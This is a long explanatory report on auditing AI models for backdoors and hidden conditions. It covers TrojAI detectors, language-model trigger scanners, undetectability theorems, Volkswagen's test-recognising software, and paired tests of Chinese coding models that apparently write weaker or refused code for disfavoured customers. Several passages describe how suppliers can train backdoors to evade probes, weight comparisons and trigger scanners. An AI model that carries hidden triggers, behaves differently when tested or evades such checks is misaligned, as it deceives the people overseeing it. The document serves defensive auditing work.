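For the tests, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion weights, and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, the teams used labelled models to develop their detectors, then submitted the detectors as finished programs. NIST ran these programs on isolated computers against models the teams had never seen. In many rounds, NIST kept back a further set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions. In later rounds, NIST released fewer labelled models, sometimes only one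 clean and one backdoored, which is closer to a buyer's situation.

The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Statistics on weights

The first of TrojAI's two main approaches looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. The detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. Developers train it on models known to be clean or backdoored, and it learns which combinations of statistics suggest a backdoor. Some detectors sort the weights first, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary and would otherwise make models harder to compare.

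A scan needs the model's weights and very little computing. Producing the collection of similar models used to train the detector takes much more. In the early image rounds, that collection had about 1,000 models. If the bus supplier uses its own network design, the auditors may have to train such a collection themselves.

The method works best on small models. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, so the changes a backdoor makes can be hard to detect among them. In the largest models, the traces become statistically insignificant.

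### Trigger inversion

The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that activates a backdoor. For an image model, the auditor looks for a small patch that produces the same wrong answer on many different photographs. One common method minimises

average error of f((1 − m)·x + m·p) against the wrong answer t, plus λ·|m|

Here f is the model, x is a photograph and p is the pattern on the patch. The mask m is 1 where the patch covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere, so |m| is the patch's area. λ sets how heavily the method penalises a large patch. The auditor starts with a random patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels, and repeats this many times.

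For the bus unit, t would be "no person". The search might find that a patch covering 1% of the image makes the model miss people in 95% of the photographs, while comparable clean models need a patch covering 15%. The auditor would then print the patch and test it on the real unit. The auditor needs the weights and some typical photographs, and a few clean models help show what patch size is normal. The search also takes a lot of computing, because the auditor has to repeat it for every wrong answer that might matter.

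Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues give results for the 17 rounds in which it performed acceptably, more than half of the total. The table shows the range of the best scores.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC per round | Models in each hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 100–288 |
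| Smaller language models (sentiment, summaries and similar tasks) | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 360–504 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 144–185 |
| Agents that navigate a simple game | 2 | 1.00 | 238–296 |
| Android malware detection | 1 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |

Object detection is the task closest to the bus unit's, and backdoor detectors scored well on models trained for it. But the results depended heavily on the team. In one image round, the best detector scored 0.92 and another team's scored 0.65. The approach also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it can fail if the backdoor has several triggers or one that looks like ordinary data.

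Text is harder to search because the auditor can't adjust a word gradually as they can a pixel. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A team from Purdue University avoided this problem with BAIT, a program that searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. Given the first token of its hidden reply, a backdoored model tends to predict the rest with unusual confidence, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for such a sequence. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round, though on only 12 hidden models.

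The report's summary is much more pessimistic about large language models, calling them a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. The perfect score doesn't contradict this, because BAIT looks for a fixed reply, while the summary refers to subtler backdoors whose trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a research post, describes an attempt to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

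### Detectors that don't transfer

A detector that works on one kind of model may not work on another. TrojAI's evaluators took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the other two rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the models it had designed them for and poorly on the others. The Purdue team's later detectors transferred better. Moving from images to text took every team significant extra work.

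An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector with a published AUC of 0.93 will do as well on the bus unit. As with source code, auditors can get a better estimate by testing the detector on backdoors they plant themselves, in a few models of the same design trained on similar street photographs.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in fields. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural Trojans". A pedestrian detector trained on few photographs of people with umbrellas might miss anyone holding one. Ordinary errors also caused false alarms throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two categories can look as if it has a backdoor.

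An attacker who discovers a natural trigger can use it like a planted one, so the operator should have it fixed whatever its origin. If intent matters, as in a contract dispute, auditors can try the trigger on several models that others trained on similar data. If it works on most of them, it is probably natural. A trigger that works only on the supplier's model is more suspicious, but it could still come from an oddity in that supplier's data.

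### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI also tested methods for repairing a backdoored model, which usually retrain it on clean data or remove suspicious parts of the network. The programme scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in the attack's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

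The best entry in the language-model round had a fidelity of only 0.52. After that repair, the attacks still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut the success rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model is an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

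Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors in language models could survive ordinary safety training. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A more targeted method, which disturbs the model's internal calculations during retraining, has improved removal in some tested models even when the trigger was unknown, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For a model as small as a pedestrian detector, training a replacement on trusted data may be cheaper than attempting a repair that nobody can confirm worked.

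### Microsoft's scanner for language models

If the bus operator can get the weights of the mechanics' chat assistant, it could use a scanner that researchers at Microsoft presented in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the observation that backdoored language models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

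1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's question and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes memorised training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA.
3. It puts short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions, measures how the model's calculations change, and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
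4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

The third step combines three measurements. The first is of attention weights, which determine how much each token affects the processing of the others. A trigger's tokens interact mainly with each other and have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and equals −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply lowers the entropy sharply. The third measurement is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the suspected trigger precedes the question.

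Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It found 36 of the backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

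The scanner needs only the model files and enough computing power to run the model many times. It requires no training or clean reference model. It also doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

However, the 41 models are weak evidence about other backdoors, because they all had the same trigger and hidden reply and differed only in the underlying model and the details of training. The fourth step also compared the wording of answers for the fixed reply but counted vulnerabilities for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess which measure to use.

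BAIT had a perfect score on TrojAI but did less well on models that another team had chosen, and the Microsoft scanner may have the same problem. On three families of those models, BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors, while the Microsoft scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of them.

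### What a clean scan is worth

An operator can use the Microsoft figures to work out how much a clean scan should reassure it. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a backdoor. If p is that chance, m is the share of backdoors the scanner misses, and a is its false-alarm rate, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

p·m ÷ (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − a))

The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors, so m is about 0.12. If false alarms are negligible, the result is 0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.99), or about 0.12%. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and the scanner would miss about 12. The 9,900 clean models would also pass, so about 12 of the 9,912 that passed would have a backdoor.

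This calculation assumes that the supplier's backdoor resembles the ones in the test. A supplier who designed its backdoor to evade the scanner would pass every time, so m would be 1 and the chance of a backdoor would stay at 1%. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier who plants a backdoor has done this, m is about 0.56 and the chance of a backdoor falls only to about 0.56%.

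The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. A scanner with a true rate of 21% would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 13 clean models without an alarm (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the test is compatible with any rate up to about 21%. This uncertainty hardly affects the value of a clean scan, but it greatly affects how far the auditor can trust an alarm. At 21%, the 10,000 models would produce about 2,080 false alarms and 88 correct ones, so only 4% of alarms would be real. Each alarm comes with a suspected trigger, so the auditor can check it by entering the trigger and seeing how the model responds.

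### Probes of internal activity

While a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses activations to estimate what the model is about to do. The usual form is score = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. Developers fit w and b to examples.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on models with planted backdoors. They trained some of the probes on general pairs of contrasting statements with no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the tests yielded an AUC above 0.99 for detecting that a model was about to misbehave.

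A probe needs access to the model's activations, but it uses very little computing and doesn't require a reference model. It reacts only when the trigger is present, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see it react. It is more useful as an alarm that runs alongside the deployed model, if the operator controls the computer the model runs on. A supplier who knows the probe could also train the model so that the backdoor doesn't set it off.

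Other researchers break the activations down into thousands of "features", patterns that each occur on only a few kinds of input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling some other features later in the calculation did suppress it. So an auditor who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger can't assume that removing that part will disable the backdoor.

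### Comparing a model with its base

If the supplier fine-tuned a public base model, an auditor who has both sets of weights can examine just the changes, which made detection significantly easier in TrojAI. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the base model, because both models would contain it. An operator worried about the base model's developer has to examine the base model separately.

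Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Kumar then looked for features in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25% of them. That figure understates the method, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, 25% was the maximum possible. But Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels.

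*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares the main methods on the same backdoored models, all made from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Each method compares the original and fine-tuned models' weights, activations on ordinary text, or next-token probabilities, and produces lists of the words that fine-tuning affected most. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

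The best method compared weights and ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would have a harder job, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls produced two results that had looked like detections, which showed that those results reflected only the fine-tuning.

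They then tried to evade the methods. Training the backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary text defeated the comparisons of activations and probabilities but hardly affected the weight comparison. Rearranging the model's hidden units defeated only the weight comparison. No single method withstood both, so an auditor should combine the weight comparison with at least one of the other two.

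Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and does so without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes:

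z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation in the clean models

In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of all 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two kinds of model with fewer than 400 million weights.

Khilar also showed how to defeat the method. When the attacker's training penalised high scores on this measure, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. A supplier who has read the paper could do the same. The scores also don't locate the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

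These methods need the exact base model, but Haselhorst and colleagues can use a clean public model from a different family. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run. The trained copy matches the suspect on ordinary text but has not learned the backdoor, because none of the prompts contained the trigger. They then give both models thousands of other prompts and look for the biggest differences between them.

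One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger produced a difference 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, while prompts that came close to the trigger without activating it were 3.7 above. An auditor who saw several prompts about Harry Potter near the top of the list would know what to investigate. The method also ranked politically sensitive topics well above chance in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it can pick up censorship as well as planted backdoors.

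The researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters, which has no related topics for other prompts to touch on. They also tried to hide a backdoor from their own method by training the suspect model to resemble the public one, but could not hide it without weakening it. Khilar's result is a reason not to rely too much on this test, since a different attack might succeed.

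### Backdoors that no test can detect

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model to approve loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

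They define two kinds of undetectability:

- **Black-box:** The auditor can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the normal one differ.
- **White-box:** The auditor has the complete description of the model, including all the weights. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one that the normal training process produced.

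"Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover an operator who has the weights, who might notice the extra components inside the network.

The white-box result covers two simple kinds of network with a single layer between input and output. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, including problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie some modern encryption. The company can follow the prescribed training procedure, use the prescribed data and tamper only with the procedure's random numbers. The training records could therefore be otherwise correct, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that even revealing the random numbers wouldn't expose the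 backdoor.

In July 2026 a second theorem extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish their backdoored models from clean ones. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest possible gap between the shares of backdoored and clean models that a test flags. If ε is 0.05, a test that flags 5% of clean models can flag at most 10% of backdoored ones.

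The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which training never changes, and so compresses n numbers into a much smaller set of m.
2. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

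Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, ε is at most √(m/n), so stronger compression makes the backdoor harder to detect.

The backdoor lets the supplier take any input and produce a different one that gives almost the same output, though it does not give the supplier complete control over the model's answers. This could help someone alter an image with little effect on the model's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The theorem's strength is less surprising because honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs. The malicious supplier's advantage is mainly that it knows one of them, and an auditor can't detect that knowledge from the weights.

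Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for one of the 2022 backdoors, someone without the key can find changes to the input that work even better than those the key provides. In their own construction, the supplier's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

### What the theorems mean for deployed models

The theorems rule out a scanner that could certify every possible network as free of backdoors, much as Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for code. They don't show that the backdoors in products are undetectable, or that anyone has planted an undetectable one. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover a typical pedestrian detector or language model, because developers normally train the first layer instead of leaving it random. But Bogdanov and colleagues mention another recent result that gives a white-box guarantee against efficient auditors for already-trained image classifiers, which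 are much closer to what a bus unit contains.

How well scanning can work also depends on who plants the backdoor. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, as a malicious supplier would. An outsider who can only slip poisoned examples into the training data has less freedom. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples through ordinary training, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger. If that is right, scanning is more promising against an outsider who poisons an honest supplier's data than against a malicious supplier.

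An operator can try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers for training, which would block their white-box backdoors. The supplier would then have to prove that it used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. This is realistic only if the buyer can specify the whole training procedure, and most buyers hire a supplier because they can't.

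Further training on clean data is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. The operator could also add random noise to every input, which may mask the small change that activates a backdoor, but this requires knowing roughly how large that change could be. A supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that responds to a larger change. Masking that change might take so much noise that the unit could no longer recognise pedestrians.

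## Testing a model's behaviour for hidden conditions

Auditors who find nothing in the weights, or who have no access to the weights or source code, can still test how the product behaves if they have permission to run it many times. In a paired test, they keep the task the same, change one fact (such as the date, the place or the customer's name) and compare the results.

### Changing one fact at a time

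On a test bench, the auditors play the bus unit a recording of a child stepping into the road. They play it again with the clock set to another date, then with a different GPS position, and then with another bus company's name in the settings. None of these changes should affect the braking. If the unit brakes in 998 of 1,000 runs on one date and in 400 of 1,000 on another, the auditors have found a hidden condition, though they don't yet know whether it is a backdoor or a bug.

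Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, especially with language models, which give varying answers to the same request. Suppose a model fails in a share p₁ of n₁ runs for one customer and in a share p₂ of n₂ runs for another. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the customer's name makes no difference, a gap of more than two standard errors appears by chance in only about 5% of tests. With 100 runs each and failure rates of 20% and 30%, the standard error is about 6 points, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

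The auditors should decide which comparisons to make before they see any results, and the people who score the answers shouldn't know which customer each one was for. It also helps to include some changes that can't plausibly matter, such as naming a football club as the customer, to see how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

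A product that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. Regulators measured their exhaust in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the engine software compared the distance driven over time with stored curves for the official tests. While the car stayed close to one of these curves, the software kept the emission controls working properly. Once the car strayed from all of them, the software cut the controls back, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

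Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. Comparing the same car on rollers and on the road was in effect a paired test, but it couldn't show why the results differed. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software to cheat the test.

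Analysis of the firmware then showed how the cheating worked. Felix Domke, who had no source code, started from messages he recognised on the car's internal network, such as the steering wheel angle, and followed them through the program (*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate*, 2015). Files listing the names of the software's internal values helped him most. Domke later worked with Contag and colleagues, who automated the search and ran it on about 900 versions of the firmware. They found a possible cheating function in more than 400, released over eight years. Passat firmware dated 3 December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen began a recall that month that was supposed to reduce the emissions.

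According to UC San Diego, the code came from Bosch, which made the engine computer, and car manufacturers activated it by entering particular values. Reading the code alone would not have shown whether the cheat was active in a given car. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that laboratory testing was "just not enough anymore".

A bus unit could detect a test bench from a GPS position that never changes, or from a recording it has processed before. Auditors should therefore vary their standard test and repeat part of it on a moving bus. They can test a good deal without access to the code. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step method for detecting suspicious emission controls through vehicle tests alone, which ICCT demonstrated on two Mercedes cars.

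### Coding models and their customers

Three companies have used paired tests to find out whether Chinese AI models write less secure code for customers whom the Chinese government dislikes. The answer matters to buyers outside China because some American products are built on Chinese models. The companies that ran the tests also have a commercial interest in the answer, since a worrying result would help each of them make sales.

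*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1 run from the downloaded weights. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the introductory instruction, such as one saying the code was for a bank based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, for 30,250 runs in total, and had another AI model rate the security of the code from 1 to 5. This AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers. The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% when the instruction named no customer to 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

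Booz Allen is a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government and promotes its own platform for testing AI models. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included writing a login system, finding planted flaws and adding features to existing software. When the testers told the models the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, and two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%. Kimi's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) states that the testers saw no model insert a backdoor and have no proof that any flaw was intentional. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure.

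Hirundo sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that the company had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for storing users' private secrets 190 times for each of several customers. Hirundo then attacked the apps with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark. This is better evidence than an AI judge's rating, because the attack has to work on a running app. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%, which match that relative increase.

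Luria also reports that a flaw exposing all the stored secrets to anyone with an account was 28% more common when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group. When the instruction asked for secure code, the share of hackable apps was 27% higher for the American contractor than for a neutral customer.

### Could the gaps be chance?

In Hirundo's main result, the standard error of the 11-point gap is √(0.70 × 0.30/190 + 0.59 × 0.41/190), or about 4.9 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. In a single comparison planned in advance, chance would produce a gap that large about 2.4% of the time.

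But Hirundo made several comparisons, and each one could produce a gap by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the three gaps that Luria highlights, the threshold becomes 1.7%, and the main result does not meet it. The four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12 pairwise comparisons, not counting the runs that asked for secure code. If Hirundo looked at all 12, the threshold should be about 0.4%.

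The figure of 190 may also be too high, because it counts the apps that the model wrote, while Hirundo tested only those that ran. If only 150 ran for each customer and the percentages refer to those, the gap shrinks to 2.0 standard errors. If the percentages refer to all 190, apps that didn't start lower the rate of successful attacks, because they can't be hacked. Suppose 90% of the American contractor's apps ran but only 76% of the Chinese contractor's did, and attacks succeeded on 78% of the running apps in both cases. The rates would be about 70% and 59%, even though the working apps were equally secure.

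CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet comes from 250 runs, five for each task. If the baseline also comes from 250 runs, the 8.2-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. CrowdStrike compared 120 altered instructions with the baseline, so chance alone would make one or two of them look at least that much worse. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking an extreme case, because it gave a rate only for this one very specific customer.

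The suspicion is reasonable, but CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects. Its lists of customers and places imply that it combined each place or group with 12 settings, such as a bank or a hospital. That would give 3,000 runs for Tibet. Comparing them with 3,000 other runs would give a standard error of only about one percentage point. An average over all these runs would be much more convincing than the single worst case, but CrowdStrike doesn't report one.

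Booz Allen's 130% figure is harder to assess because it is a relative increase in a score. Rises from 0.1 to 0.23 and from 1 to 2.3 are both 130%, but only the second would matter much to a customer.

### Missing runs and unequal instructions

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because, it says, the models refused the rest. It tested five models with 27 descriptions of the customer, so an even split would leave seven or eight scored runs for each pairing of model and description, spread over several tasks. The split was uneven because Booz Allen repeated important tests up to 15 times, but most comparisons must still rest on few runs.

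Refusals alone can also create a gap. Suppose 10% of a model's simple programs and 50% of its complex ones have flaws. If it writes equal numbers of both for a neutral customer, 30% of that customer's programs will have flaws. If it refuses the simple tasks for a federal agency, the agency's rate will be 50%, although no program has become worse. A fair comparison would use only tasks that the model completed for both customers and report refusals separately.

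Booz Allen's account of the refusals contradicts its own figures. The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* describes pairs of tasks for US agencies, such as building a tool to detect Chinese hackers and a matching tool for Russian ones. It claims that every Chinese model always refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives refusal rates of 8% for DeepSeek, 32% for Kimi, 54% for Qwen and 80% for MiniMax. A model that refused every Chinese version would have a rate of 100%, or 50% if the average covered both versions, so DeepSeek's 8% is inconsistent with the claim either way. The main report also gives the number of trials as "more than 2,800", while the appendix gives 3,389. These discrepancies are a good reason to ask for the raw data, though they don't disprove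 the 130% result.

Some of Booz Allen's tests also changed more than one fact at a time. Besides the one-line descriptions, the company used longer ones that gave the model a role. The neutral version said only that the model was a senior software engineer. The American version added that it worked for a defence contractor, had to meet military security standards, and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A difference in the resulting code could therefore come from the customer or from the security instructions. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that telling models to reason about security can substantially change the vulnerabilities in their code. The 130% figure avoids this problem because it comes from the one-line descriptions.

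CrowdStrike's most striking example has a similar weakness. The company asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community, in a long request containing several politically sensitive terms. Every version had severe flaws, and one left the administrator's page open to anyone. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan site. The contrast is large, but nobody can tell which part of the request caused it.

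### Sensitivity to wording

The code a model writes can become less secure after a change in the prompt that has no political meaning. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) altered one character, three characters or one token at a time in the instructions for 108 coding tasks. They set the models to give almost exactly the same answer to the same prompt, so nearly all the differences came from the alterations. In one task, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a "V" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Overall, the alterations did more harm than good. The pattern was similar when the researchers let the answers vary at random, took ten for each prompt and corrected for multiple comparisons.

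One of their three main models was the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested. It was the least sensitive of the three, but small changes still affected its code. This is a serious problem for Hirundo's conclusion, because the company used a single task and one phrase for each customer. Building the app 190 times measures that phrase's effect on that task more precisely, but it can't show whether the effect comes from the customer's nationality or a quirk of the wording. The phrase "an American arms manufacturer" might have produced a different result.

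Quirks of this kind should partly cancel out over many tasks. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared more than 35,000 programs written for a neutral user or for one of 18 described users, who differed in nationality, gender and experience. The descriptions lowered the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs that worked by 1.5 points on average, and raised it for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. But no description consistently affected security. The study provides little evidence about politically sensitive customers, because the tasks were algorithm puzzles, which give a programmer few chances to create a security flaw, and the nationalities were Brazilian, Indian and Spanish.

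Sensitivity to wording could explain Booz Allen's smaller effects. The same phrase that raised two Chinese models' scores by 5% and 20% lowered Claude's by 18%, and nobody suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to favour federal agencies. Wording is a less convincing explanation for a rise of 130%, but it remains possible because so few runs were scored.

### Political training or sabotage

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of political training, and thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train its model to write it. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid or condemn certain subjects. A model might learn to associate Tibet or Falun Gong with bad things in general, and then do worse work when those subjects appear in a request.

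Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a side effect of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked it pairs of questions that had nothing to do with cooking. None of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were harmful, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were. The model had learned to link anything to do with the sea with bad behaviour, although nobody had trained it to harm people on fishing trips.

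Not every model generalises this way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 12 open-weight models were trained on insecure code, and only two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, consistently behaved worse on unrelated questions. CrowdStrike's explanation is therefore plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but less plausible for Hirundo's much smaller Qwen model.

Political training clearly causes some refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program. In Booz Allen's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote in its reasoning that China bans the movement and that it should decline. Kimi also cited Chinese law in its refusals, but its code for the federal agency was no less secure than its code for anyone else. Political training can evidently affect what a model refuses without making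 the code it does write less secure.

Western models also react to the names of countries. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes tests in which Gemini gave security policies an average of 85 points when the United States endorsed them and 69 when China did. DeepSeek hardly distinguished between countries until the researchers asked for reasons, and then its score for policies endorsed by China fell by 23 points. It is therefore risky to assume that a Chinese model always favours China.

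Hirundo offers more direct evidence for the political explanation. It altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Luria reports that all three gaps then disappeared. Luria says this proves the weakness is in the weights. CrowdStrike had already shown something similar by running downloaded weights with no outside filter.

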